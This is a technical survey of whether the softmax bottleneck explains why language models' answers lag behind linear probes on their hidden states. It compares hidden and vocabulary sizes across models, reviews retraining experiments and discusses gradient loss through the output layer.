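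### Errors among improbable tokens

The rank limit most affects the ordering of the whole vocabulary. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) counts how many complete token orderings a typical matrix can produce. When *d* is 2, 12 of the 24 orderings of four tokens are feasible, as are 90 of the roughly 3.6 million orderings of ten tokens. For any *d* up to half of *V*, the feasible share shrinks faster than exponentially as *d* grows. A model therefore cannot produce every ordering of its tokens, but most of the ordering concerns tokens that it should never output.

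Errors among the lowest-ranked tokens can still surface when a model samples. Most text generators use truncation sampling, which discards tokens below some probability before drawing one. This removes many of the improbable tokens that the rank limit has made too probable. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) argue in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that this is why developers rarely noticed the softmax bottleneck.

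Finlayson and colleagues give a toy example with one dimension and three tokens, to which the model assigns 33%, 50% and 17%. A true distribution of 0%, 70% and 30% has practically the same average row, so a model trained on it could produce the same output. The first token could then have a third of the probability without ever being right, and any threshold that removed it would also remove the third token, which is right 30% of the time. Their sampling method rejects a token if some distribution close to the model's output has practically the same average row but gives that token zero probability.

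Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 models continuing web text, and scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text. With settings close to greedy decoding, scores rose from 87.1 to 89.6 for the largest model and by 1.8 to 2.8 points for the other three. When each method used its best settings, none consistently scored highest. In one comparison, human judges preferred the new method 43% of the time and the standard one 38%. Using more information about *W* improved the scores, which they take as direct evidence that the bottleneck causes errors. These results concern the quality of open-ended text from models with a *d* of roughly a thousand, and don't show how large the errors are in models with a larger *d*.

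Such errors hardly affect greedy answers to factual questions, because the rank limit does not stop the right token from ranking first, as Godey and Artzi showed. But they could affect measures that compare improbable answers. In *Inside-Out*, K based on answer probability depends on whether the model ranks "Volvo Buses", with a probability of about 0, above "BMW Group", with 0.1%. If the rank limit distorts the order of such answers, it could lower that K and widen the probe's lead over answer probability, but not its lead over P(True), which compares only two tokens.

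## Hidden size and vocabulary size in current models

The estimate that about *d*/(2 ln *V*) tokens can lead together depends only on hidden size *d* and vocabulary size *V*, which developers publish in the configuration file when they release a model's weights. These sizes vary enough between models to allow a rough test of the hypothesis. If a low ratio of *d* to *V* caused the probe–generation gap, the gap should be largest in the models with the lowest ratio.

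### Sizes of open-weight models

DeepSeek V4 Pro has a *d* of 7,168 and a *V* of 129,280, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *DeepSeek V4* lists the same values and gives the smaller V4 Flash the same *V* and a *d* of 4,096. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, also gives a *d* of 7,168 and rounds *V* to 160,000. The configuration file from its developer, Moonshot AI, gives the exact figure, 163,840. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* reports a *d* of 6,144 and a *V* of 154,880 for that model, and the newer GLM-5.3 uses the same base model. Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* reports the same *d* as the GLM models and a slightly smaller *V* for the predecessor of MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

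Four older models are useful for comparison: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, and the November 2024 version of Mistral Large. OneThingAI hosts DeepSeek-V3's configuration code, and the sizes for Mistral Large appear in Hugging Face's *Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411-exl2*.

| Model | *d* | *V* | *V*/*d* | *d*/(2 ln *V*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7,168 | 129,280 | 18 | 305 |
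| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4,096 | 129,280 | 32 | 174 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 163,840 | 23 | 299 |
| GLM-5.3 | 6,144 | 154,880 | 25 | 257 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 6,144 | 152,576 | 25 | 257 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 201,088 | 70 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 129,280 | 18 | 305 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 12,288 | 32,768 | 2.7 | 591 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 128,256 | 7.8 | 696 |

The largest models no longer have the largest *d*. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but less than half its *d*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (16 of 896 in Kimi K3). Developers can add parameters by adding experts, without increasing *d*. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same *d* and *V* as DeepSeek-V3, and a configuration file on Hugging Face shows that GLM-5.3 has the same *d*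 and *V* as GLM-5.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these sizes for their closed models, but in 2024 researchers could infer *d* from the outputs of some commercial services. A model's outputs vary in only about *d* independent directions. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* counted those directions and estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's *d* was about 4,096. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post about that work, gave roughly even odds that the true value was 4,608, a size that would suit the chips of the time.

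### Why *V*/*d* is the wrong measure

Discussions of the softmax bottleneck usually compare *d* with *V*. DeepSeek V4 Pro's log-probabilities can vary in only 7,168 of 129,279 possible directions, or about 5.5%. This ratio matters for the exact matching that the rank theorem covers, but answering a factual question requires only that one or a few tokens be more probable than the rest.

The estimated number of tokens that can lead together depends much more on *d* than on *V*. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Pro's vocabulary or halving its *d* would raise *V*/*d* from 18 to 36, but doubling the vocabulary would lower the estimate from 305 to 288, while halving *d* would lower it to 152. This is because the estimate depends on *V* only through its logarithm.

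Models with very different capacities can also have the same *V*/*d*. Mistral 7B, with a *d* of 4,096 and a *V* of 32,000, has the same ratio as Llama 3.1 405B. By the estimate for random rows, Mistral 7B can rank about 197 tokens together and Llama 3.1 405B about 696.

A better measure compares *d* with the number of tokens, *m*, that have to lead together. The estimate can be turned around to give the *d* that random rows require:

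$$d > 2m \ln V$$

With gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary, the largest in the table, this comes to about 24 dimensions for a question with one right answer and about 220 for listing Germany's nine neighbours. Even this model, which has the least room, has 2,880 dimensions, 13 times what the list of neighbours requires.

The length of the hidden state is a stricter limit. If that length is √*d* and the rows are random with length 1, about 13 tokens can share 99% of the probability equally in gpt-oss-120b, 41 in DeepSeek V4 Pro and 110 in Llama 3.1 405B. Nine neighbours still fit in every model. These figures are only a guide, because trained rows differ from random ones.

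*V*/*d* might still affect how well a model learns, since the training signal passes back through the output layer. That would be a different mechanism from the one in the hypothesis.

### The three models in *Inside-Out*

*V*/*d* might still predict the gap even if it is a poor measure in theory. The models that Gekhman and colleagues compared are useful for checking this because they have similar total sizes, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, but their ratios differ ninefold. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a *d* of 4,096 and a *V* of 128,256, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct has a *d* of 3,584 and a *V* of 256,000. Mistral-7B-Instruct has a *d* of 4,096 and a *V* of 32,000. Its third version raised *V* to 32,768, which is too small a change to affect the comparison.

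Gekhman and colleagues report results that allow three comparisons. The first is the probe's relative lead over the best output-based score in K, the share of right–wrong answer pairs ranked in the correct order. The second is how many points of accuracy the probe gains over taking the most probable answer when one answer is chosen from the 1,000 samples. The third is the share of questions for which no sampled answer was right, which follows from the accuracy of a hypothetical judge who always picks a right answer if the samples contain one.

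| Model | *V*/*d* | *d*/(2 ln *V*) | Probe's lead in K | Probe's lead in choosing an answer | Questions with no right sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 197 | about 49% | 2.0 points | 61.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 | 174 | 14% | 1.8 points | 55.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71 | 144 | 57% | 0.5 points | 50.2% |

The gap in K does not follow the order of *V*/*d*. Gemma has the largest ratio and the largest gap, as the hypothesis predicts, but Mistral has the smallest ratio and a gap three and a half times as large as Llama's. Because the published averages are rounded, Mistral's gap could be anywhere between about 46% and 52%, but the order would be the same across that range.

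The other two measures show the opposite of what was predicted. Using the probe to choose an answer helps least in Gemma, which is also the model most likely to produce a right answer at least once. Neither measure is a clean test. The share of questions with no right sample depends on what a model knows as well as on what it can express. A randomly chosen sample was right 11.3% of the time for Gemma and 16.4% for Llama, but Gemma's samples more often included a right answer, so they seem to be more varied.

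The number of tokens that can lead together does not explain the pattern either. It ranks the models in the same order as *V*/*d*, but Gemma's value is only 27% below Mistral's, while the gaps in K differ by a factor of four. All three values are also far higher than these questions require, since each question has one right answer.

Gemma 2 is an awkward example of the bottleneck for another reason. Its output layer passes each logit through a function that keeps it between −30 and 30:

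$$z'_v = 30 \tanh\left(\frac{z_v}{30}\right)$$

Because this function is not linear, the rank of the log-probabilities is no longer limited to *d* + 1. Gemma, which has the largest gap in K, is the only one of the three models without this limit. The function always increases with the logit, so it leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, as sigsoftmax and the learnable functions do. The cap still allows a near one-hot output, because the largest possible lead is 60 and Gemma's vocabulary requires a lead of about 17 for a probability of 99%.

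Comparing three models can't prove much. Three gaps can fall in six orders, so the predicted order would come up about one time in six even if *V*/*d* had no effect, and a match would have been weak support. The mismatch is also weak evidence against a modest effect, because other differences between the models could hide it. They had different training data, tokenizers and instruction tuning. Llama's gap in K is small largely because its P(True) is good, which may have more to do with its instruction tuning than with its output layer. But the comparison makes it unlikely that *V*/*d* is the main cause of the gap, since a ninefold difference in the ratio should then have been easier to see.

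### Model size within one family

Models from the same family share more of their training data and methods, which makes the comparison fairer. The OLMo 2 models that Ye and colleagues tested on rare facts share a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, but only the smallest has a different *d*:

| Model | *d* | *V*/*d* | Layers | Gap on rare entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 24 | 32 | 22.1 points |
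| OLMo 2 13B | 5,120 | 20 | 40 | 16.5 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5,120 | 20 | 64 | 11.1 points |

The gap shrank by 5.6 points from the 7B to the 13B model, where *d* grew by a quarter, and by 5.4 points from the 13B to the 32B model, where *d* did not change. The second drop must come from something other than the width of the output layer, such as the additional layers or the larger number of parameters in each layer. The first drop could have the same cause.

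The rank limit cannot explain either drop, because the questions had only four options. The gap can therefore shrink in larger models even when the bottleneck plays no part. If the gap on open-ended questions also shrank in larger models, that would fit the hypothesis, but it would fit many other explanations too.

Models can also answer more questions correctly without any change in *d* or *V*. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that the official release of August 2026 kept the preview's structure and raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, from 37.7 to 42.7 without tools. The developers may have taught the model new facts or better reasoning, or made it better at using what it already knew. In each case, the preview's output layer was wide enough for the additional right answers, unless training had to rearrange the rows of *W* to reach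 them, which would be a matter of alignment, not rank.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash have the same vocabulary, but *d* is 1.75 times as large in V4 Pro. Researchers could train answer probes on the final hidden states of both and compare the gaps between probes and answers. A smaller gap in V4 Pro would not show that *d* was responsible, however, because V4 Pro also has more layers (61 against 43) and more experts per layer (384 against 256). Godey and Artzi's training runs kept the stack of layers fixed and varied only the rank of the output layer. Running answer probes on those eight models would show whether the gap widens as the rank falls from 4,096 to 32.

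## Final-layer probes compared with the unembedding matrix

A linear answer probe on the final hidden state scores answers the same way the output layer does, so it has the same rank limit. If such a probe beats the model's own logits, a shortage of dimensions cannot be the direct cause of the gap.

### Why the probe has the same limit

To choose between Canberra and Sydney, the model compares two logits and the probe compares two scores:

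$$z_C - z_S = (w_C - w_S)\cdot h, \qquad s_C - s_S = (\theta_C - \theta_S)\cdot h + (b_C - b_S)$$

In both cases, a flat boundary divides the space of hidden states into a Canberra side and a Sydney side. The difference between two rows of *W* is therefore a linear probe. Garcia credits Park and colleagues with formalising this geometry through the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its hidden states.

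The same holds for any number of answers. If the probe's vectors are the rows of a matrix Θ, its scores for *N* contexts are *H*Θ^⊤ plus one constant per answer. The rank of these scores is at most *d* + 1, the same limit as for the model's log-probabilities. The vectors of a probe that scored all *V* tokens could replace *W*, and those of a probe that scores nine digits could replace nine rows of *W*. The model would then rank those answers as the probe does, except for the effect of the constants, which some output layers also include.

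Ruscio and Thompson's probe, which scores how well a hidden state matches a candidate's vector, is no exception if the score is linear in the hidden state. With a learned matrix *M* and a candidate vector *e*_a, such a score is:

$$s(h,a) = h^{\top} M e_a = (M e_a)\cdot h$$

*Me*_a acts as a new row for answer *a*, with *d* entries like the old one.

Many researchers train probes on the last layer's output before the final normalization. This makes little difference with the usual normalization, because the gains are fixed and rescaling the vector does not change which logit is highest. The output layer's choice is therefore also linear in the vector before normalization.

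So if a linear final-layer probe gets a question right, some output layer with the same *d* would rank the right answer first among the same options. This argument does not cover nonlinear probes, probes on earlier layers, or correctness probes. It also considers one task at a time, while a real output layer has to handle all tasks.

### The advantages a probe keeps

A probe can still be more accurate than the model's own output because it is trained on labelled examples and chooses from a short list, while the model's answer must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

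The list of candidate tokens can greatly affect the result, as it did on Garcia's counting prompts. Qwen3-8B seldom ranked the right digit first among the nine digits, and never did so in the whole vocabulary. About 84% of tokens have longer rows than the average digit. In a separate run, Garcia doubled or tripled the length of the digits' rows without changing their directions. The right digit then came first in the whole vocabulary about 26.5% of the time, up from 0% and close to the 26.8% it achieved among the nine digits alone. The longer rows helped digits outrank spaces and commas but did not help the right digit outrank the wrong ones.

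A token's row also has to give suitable logits wherever the token can appear. The row for "3" is used after "March" and "Chapter" as well as after a request to count cats.

A small example shows how rows can fail without any shortage of dimensions. Suppose the hidden state is (*n*, 1), where *n* is the count, and digit *k* has the row (2*k*, −*k*²). Its logit is:

$$z_k = 2kn - k^2 = n^2 - (n-k)^2$$

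The right digit always has the highest logit. For a count of 3, the digits 1 to 5 get 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Two dimensions are enough for any number of digits, by the same method as the polynomial construction for several right answers. If digit *k* instead has the row (0, *f*_k), where *f*_k is larger for more common digits, the logits no longer depend on *n*. The model then gives the most common digit for every count, although a probe could still read *n* exactly. This is readout misalignment, and adding dimensions would not fix it, because the rows already leave one of the two dimensions unused.

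### Gaps measured at the final layer

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about videos. They made clips that contain exactly 1 to 20 repetitions of an action and asked each model for the number. Some clips came from exercise videos, and others were simple animations, such as a disc that flashes on and off. For two models, they also recorded the last layer's output at the end of the prompt, from which the model computes the first token of its answer. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 of these vectors to predict the count. For the exercise clips, no source video appeared in both the training and the test data. These are the average errors, in repetitions:

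| Clips | Model | Error of the model's answer | Error of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, all counts | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Exercise, counts of 14 to 20 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.43 | 3.54 |
| Exercise, all counts | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Exercise, counts of 14 to 20 | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 6.35 | 2.75 |
| Animations, all counts | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.77 | 0.59 |
| Animations, all counts | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 7.75 | 0.62 |

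Each count was about equally common in these clips, so a model that always answered ten would have an average error of 5.0. Qwen3-VL's answers had a larger average error than that on both kinds of clip, and its probe had a smaller one. But for exercise clips with one to six repetitions, its answer and its probe were each within one of the true count 58.9% of the time.

The probe could have used clip length on the exercise videos, since longer ones usually contain more repetitions. But its lead was largest on the animations, which all last four seconds.

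Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared the logits of the 20 single-token words from "one" to "twenty". Qwen3-VL tended to answer "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 "eighteen", largely regardless of the true count. Choosing among 20 words requires a rank far below the limit for models of this size, so the limit did not force these repeated answers. Unembedding rows that ignore the count, like those in the small example, would produce the same behaviour.

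Khoshnoodi and Bargal stress that a linear probe has no more capacity than the output layer, which is true in that both apply a linear map to a hidden state. But only the probe had labelled examples to learn from, 1,000 of them. Khoshnoodi and Bargal did not retrain any rows of the unembedding matrix, and they leave the cause of the favourite numbers to future work. A written answer of 10 or more also usually takes two digit tokens, and therefore two hidden states, while the probe needs only one hidden state.

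Garcia trained a nine-way classifier on Qwen3-8B's final-layer states from text prompts. It identified the right digit in every test prompt, whereas the model's own digit logits were right 10% of the time, about as often as guessing. The direction a probe used to read the count was nearly perpendicular to the digits' rows in the unembedding matrix. At the last token of the prompt, the absolute cosine between them was at most 0.014, compared with an average of about 0.012 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. At a cosine of 0.014, moving the hidden state 10 units along the count direction changes the logit of a digit whose row has typical length by only 0.2.

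These cosines probably overstate the separation. A regression probe's vector also corrects for other features that vary with the count, so it doesn't necessarily point in the direction the hidden states move as the count rises. Garcia measured that movement more directly by taking differences between the average states for different counts, and found a cosine of 0.038, about three times the value for random directions. A probe's direction for the token the model was about to output had a cosine of 0.115 with the rows of *W*, so useful features can line up with *W* much better than the count did.

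The size of the counting gap also depends on the prompt, and the prompts behind these results were synthetic. On more natural prompts, such as a sentence about a visit to a park, Qwen3-8B in chat format counted correctly 88.7% of the time, and a probe was correct 96.3% of the time. Even with the same kind of synthetic prompt, the unmodified model's score in free generation ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on how Garcia formatted the prompt and how many tokens the model could write. Scores can therefore be meaningfully compared only within one set-up.

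Questions about sounds produce gaps as large as those for counting. In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected the language model Qwen3.5-4B to several audio encoders, which are networks that turn sound into vectors. They trained a connecting module on speech transcription, sound description and emotion recognition, then tested the system on multiple-choice questions such as which instrument is playing. The largest gap they report, 83 points, is between a probe on the audio encoder and the final answer, so it spans the whole system. In a comparison with one small encoder, the largest gap at the language model's last layer was 64 points, on music genre. A probe identified the genre of a clip 72.5% of the time, while the model chose the right letter 8.5% of the time.

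*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports another large gap. The study gave models short stories whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and then asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In each of eight models, a probe at the end of the prompt identified the answer supported by the story with about 97% accuracy or more, while the model's own choice between "Yes" and "No" was right only 35 to 52.5% of the time. But Ding and Zhang chose the best layer for each model, which may not be the final one. They also acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincide with the format of the question, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from the wording.

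Wherever the loss occurs, the rank limit cannot cause it, because choosing between "Yes" and "No" depends on one difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix, as with P(True). The gap also stayed at about 50 points across the Qwen2.5 family, from the 0.5-billion-parameter model (*d* = 896) to the 72-billion-parameter model (*d* = 8,192). Changing the form of the answer had a much larger effect. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.988 when it had to pick the direction of the cause as option A or B, but 0.263 on the plain yes-or-no question.

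### Repairs that keep the hidden size

Retraining rows at the same *d* tests whether misalignment is the cause of a gap. Jo and colleagues froze the whole system except for the rows of *W* that belong to the answer letters, at most 25,600 numbers per task. They trained these rows on labelled examples and tested them on others. As comparisons, they added only a constant to each letter's logit, retrained all the rows of *W*, and trained an ordinary probe on the same final-layer states. With one of the encoders, Whisper-Small, accuracy was:

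| Task | Original | Constants only | Letter rows | All rows | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in speech | 57.9% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| Spoken digits | 74.5% | 79.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Vocal sounds, such as coughs | 54.0% | 54.0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| City sounds | 35.2% | 40.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| Musical instruments | 14.7% | 16.7% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 59.6% |
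| Music genres | 13.7% | 14.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 79.6% |

On average, the new letter rows closed 36 points of the 37-point gap between the model's answers and the probe. The constants closed about two points, far less than Yan and colleagues recovered with constants on their logic puzzles. A standing preference for some letters was therefore only a small part of the problem. Restricting the model to letters raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on average across the encoders, since its first token was already a letter 98.5% of the time.

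The retrained rows could have learned a shortcut. The letter C should win whenever the third option is right, but because each task had its own rows, the row for C could instead have learned to respond to flutes if the flute was always option C. But Jo and colleagues also had the model choose among words such as "piano" instead of letters, and the row for "piano" works there much as it does in ordinary text. Retraining raised average accuracy in this version from 47.0% to 77.4%, so the letters were not the main obstacle. The pattern also held with a different language model, Ministral3-3B, which used the same encoder and went from 35.5% to 79.6%, compared with 80.1% for the probe.

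Garcia's nine retrained digit rows also closed much of the gap when the model could choose only among digits. Besides the gain on counting items in a passage, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 98.0% on counting characters, from 57.7% to 99.2% on list length, and from 93.3% to 100% on single-digit addition.

The passage task lagged well behind the others. Garcia attributes this largely to competition from the other 150,000 or so tokens, but that cannot be the reason when the test compares only the nine digits. The nine digit rows of the unembedding matrix then form a nine-way linear classifier, and a classifier of that kind scored 100% on final-layer states. Unless the prompts in the two tests differed in difficulty, using that classifier's weights as the rows would have worked about as well, so the shortfall must come mainly from how the new rows were fitted.

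The retrained rows failed in free generation largely because the model did not write digits. In a diagnostic run, none appeared in its first eight tokens. When Garcia restricted it to digits, it was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% before retraining. The new rows ranked the digits well against one another but seldom ranked a digit above the words the model tended to start with.

Changing the earlier layers worked better. Garcia used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's frozen weights, on two of the matrices that control how information moves between token positions in each attention layer. This added 7.67 million trainable parameters and left *W* unchanged. The correct digit then ranked first among all the tokens in the vocabulary 91.7% of the time. In free generation, the model answered 83.1% of a mixture of counting and addition prompts correctly, with a range of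 71.5% to 89.0% over five runs.

Large gaps between a final-layer probe and the output can occur even though the two calculations have a similar form. But where researchers retrained the relevant rows, most of the gap closed without any increase in *d*. This contradicts the fourth condition for the bottleneck hypothesis, that new rows at the same *d* would not help.

### Whether a late layer overwrites the answer

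A gap could also arise without misaligned rows. Each layer adds its output to a running vector. A late multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately, could overwrite a count that earlier layers had put there.

If the block erased the count completely, a probe on the last layer would fail. *RepProbe* reports an average probe error for Qwen3-VL of 4.09 at the first layer, 2.97 at layer 18 and 3.05 at the last. For Cosmos-Reason2, the errors at the same layers were 2.91, 2.51 and 2.49. The last layer therefore still held almost all the information about the count that was readable halfway through the network.

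A late block could also leave the count intact and add a strong push towards a particular number. A probe or retrained rows could learn to ignore that push, so neither experiment rules it out. Evidence from Garcia suggests that it was not the main cause in Qwen3-8B. Applying the final normalization and *W* to the state at the last token of the prompt gave the right number in 41.6% of cases at layer 26 and 38.6% at layer 35, the last layer. Accuracy fell by only three points between those layers and was below half at every layer, so the final layers had little correct output to overwrite.

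When Garcia applied LoRA to the MLP blocks alone, the model counted correctly in 96.0% of free answers, though this was a single run. At the end of the prompt, the right digit still ranked thousands of places down among possible next tokens, so the model probably wrote other words before its answer. Adapting the MLP blocks can therefore help repair counting, which fits the overwriting account but does not establish it.

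A proper test of this account would remove or alter the late MLP blocks, leave *W* unchanged, and check whether the model then produced the right number. If it did, the error would come from the layers before *W*, and the same *W* with the same *d* would be good enough.

### Whether one matrix can serve every task

A defender of the bottleneck explanation could accept these results and reply that each repair was made for a single task. The real *W* has to work for every task at once, with *V* rows in only *d* dimensions. Perhaps no single arrangement of the rows suits every task, and training produces a compromise that works less well for rare uses of a token. Small *d* would then cause the misalignment, and a larger *d* would reduce it.

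The reply is right that the repairs do not rule this out directly. When Garcia used digit rows trained on synthetic prompts in chat format, accuracy fell from 91% to 45.6%. New rows can therefore damage a task that the old rows handled. But the retraining covered only one format, so it did not penalise errors in the other. The experiment shows that rows can specialise, but it leaves open whether a single set of rows could serve both formats.

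The number of dimensions seems ample for a few tasks. Choosing among ten options depends on at most nine independent differences between rows. The six audio tasks would therefore need at most 44 directions if each had its own, and Qwen3.5-4B has 2,560. In Qwen3-8B, the directions that encode counts in natural and in synthetic prompts had a cosine of only 0.114, which leaves room for a row that combines both:

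$$w_3 = u_3 + v_3$$

Here *u*_3 reads the count in one kind of prompt and *v*_3 in the other. The two parts interfere only if hidden states from one kind of prompt also vary along the directions used for the other. They may well, since hidden states vary for many reasons besides the answer. In Garcia's passage task, 84% of the variation in the final state was between prompts with the same count. A row has to be insensitive to all that variation, across every task in which its token appears, so 44 directions is an optimistic figure. Retraining one set of digit rows on both formats and ordinary text together would test this directly.

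The difficulty does not come from the number of other rows. On the counting prompts, the right digit lost to other digits even when Garcia excluded the rest of the vocabulary. Retraining 50 more rows along with the original nine did not help either, and accuracy was 67.5% in both cases. If there is a conflict, it is between the different uses of one token, whose row has only *d* numbers for all of them. That limit depends on *d* and not on vocabulary size, and it is more like the storage limit that Zucchet and colleagues derived than the limit on rank.

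A modest increase in *d* did not improve alignment in the one pair of models that Garcia compared directly. Qwen3-14B has a *d* of 5,120, a quarter more than Qwen3-8B, but the cosine between its count direction and the digits' rows was 0.006, compared with 0.027 for the smaller model. The 0.006 is below the average for random directions. When choosing among the nine digits, Qwen3-14B was right 11.0% of the time, no better than guessing, and 58.2% of the time after only the digit rows were retrained. The two models differ in more than *d*, so this is weak evidence against the reply.

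The attention experiment is a stronger test because it left every row of *W* unchanged, including any compromises made in training. The altered model ranked the right digit first in the whole vocabulary 91.7% of the time, whereas the original never did. The existing rows could already express the counts, but the earlier layers had not been producing hidden states that those rows could decode. The test covered only counting and addition, however, and a full answer to the reply would also require showing that the altered model handled everything else as well as before. How training causes the misalignment, and whether a small *d* makes it more likely, are separate questions.

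### What this implies for recalled facts

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, is closer to factual recall than the other tests in these experiments, such as counting and naming sounds. Garcia used it as a control and found no sign of misalignment. A probe's directions had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 with the unembedding rows for the answer letters, at least ten times the value for counting. Qwen3-8B answered 70.2% of the questions correctly, and retraining the letter rows on 3,000 questions lowered accuracy to 55.6%.

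The drop shows only that retraining failed to find the best rows, since it could have returned the original ones. The retrained vectors, with 4,096 entries each, probably overfit the 3,000 examples. Better rows than the originals may exist, but the strong alignment suggests that they would not be much better. MMLU also supplies the answers as options, so results on it are weak evidence about questions like the capital of Australia, where the model has to produce the name itself.

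Garcia's other two controls gave mixed results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a probe at the end of the question could barely predict the answer, so there was no hidden answer that the output layer could have failed to produce. On questions from DROP, which ask for a number based on a passage, the model scored 20.0%, a probe 30.0% and retrained rows 28.0%. The gap between the model and the probe was far smaller than the one for counting, and retraining the rows again closed most of it.

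Probes are likely to align better with the unembedding matrix for well-known facts than for counts. Training text contains many sentences in which "Canberra" follows a mention of Australia's capital, and each one trains the model to raise that token's logit. Digits usually appear for reasons other than counting the items in a passage. Obscure facts have few training examples, so the token's unembedding row and the hidden state may not have adapted to them.

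A direct test on recalled facts would apply an answer probe to the final hidden state at the end of the question and compare it with the logits over the same candidate names. Ruscio and Thompson's method would suit this test if applied to the last layer. If a linear probe outperformed the logits there, the rank argument would point to misalignment, or at most to a conflict between a token's different uses. If it did not, the gap that correctness probes find would have to come from an earlier layer or from the difference between recognising an answer and producing it.

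## Limits that arise while the output layer is trained

Retraining a few rows of *W* closed most of the gaps on audio questions and much of the gap on counting. Suitable rows therefore existed at the same *d*, but ordinary training had not produced them. A small *d* might be part of the reason. A model learns from error signals passed back from the logits through *W* to the earlier layers, and a *W* of rank *d* can pass on only part of each signal. Godey and Artzi call this the gradient bottleneck. It could cause wrong answers even though two dimensions are, in principle, enough to express the right ones.

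### How the error signal travels back

Suppose a training text continues "The capital of Australia is" with " Canberra". The loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to that token. The gradient of the loss measures how much it would change with each logit, and for token *v* it is:

$$g_v = p_v - y_v$$

Here *y*_v is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. If the model gave Sydney 71%, Canberra 26% and Melbourne 3.5%, and Canberra came next, the gradient is 0.71 for Sydney, 0.035 for Melbourne and −0.74 for Canberra. Training moves each logit against its gradient to reduce the loss, so it should raise Canberra's logit and lower the other two.

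Training cannot set the logits directly. It can only change the rows of *W* or, by adjusting the earlier layers, the hidden state. Their gradients are:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_v} = g_v\, h, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = \sum_{v=1}^{V} g_v\, w_v = W^{\top} g$$

The list *g* has *V* entries, but *W*^⊤*g* has only *d*. If the errors make the weighted sum of the rows equal zero, the earlier layers receive no signal from them. In Llama 3 8B, the earlier layers receive signals along 4,096 of the 128,256 dimensions in which the errors can vary.

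This would do little harm if the errors varied in only a few directions, but Godey and Artzi prove that they vary in almost all of them. Suppose that every token is the only one that ever follows some context, as "earth" may be after "down-to-". Take one such context for each token and write their gradients as the rows of a table. With three tokens, and a model that gives each a probability of one third, the table is:

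$$\begin{pmatrix} -2/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & -2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & -2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the gradient with respect to the logits sums to zero, so its rank is at most *V* − 1, which is 2 here. The proof shows that the rank equals *V* − 1 for any positive probabilities. A single training step can change the table of logits by a matrix of rank at most 2*d*, with up to *d* from the new rows of *W* and up to *d* from the new hidden states. When *V* − 1 is greater than 2*d*, therefore, no step can follow the gradient exactly. Godey and Artzi show that this also holds, near the end of training, for the small batches of text that models learn from.

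Output layers with higher rank, such as the mixture of softmaxes, do not remove this limit, because the signal that returns to a hidden state of *d* numbers also has *d* numbers, no matter how the layer computes its logits. Some designs might preserve more of the useful signal than others, but Godey and Artzi note that earlier work did not aim for this.

### How much of the signal survives

A failure to match the gradient exactly could be trivial, as with the rank theorem, so Godey and Artzi measured how large it was. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of the gradient over logits, while 99.9% took up to 30,000. An output matrix designed to preserve the gradient could therefore keep a large part of it. However, on 10,000 web documents, models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families lost 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm, or length, on the way back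 through *W*.

More of the gradient survives than the 1 to 5% suggested by that figure, because the lost and surviving parts are perpendicular and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. A loss of 95% leaves 31% of the original length, and a loss of 99% leaves 14%. This agrees with the cosines between the original and surviving gradients, most of which were between 0.1 and 0.3.

The loss is also about as large as a random *W* would cause. With the sizes of Llama 3 8B, a random *W* would keep an average of *d*/*V*, or 3.2%, of the squared length. The measurements therefore show that training does not shape *W* to preserve gradients, but they don't show that trained matrices lose more than random ones.

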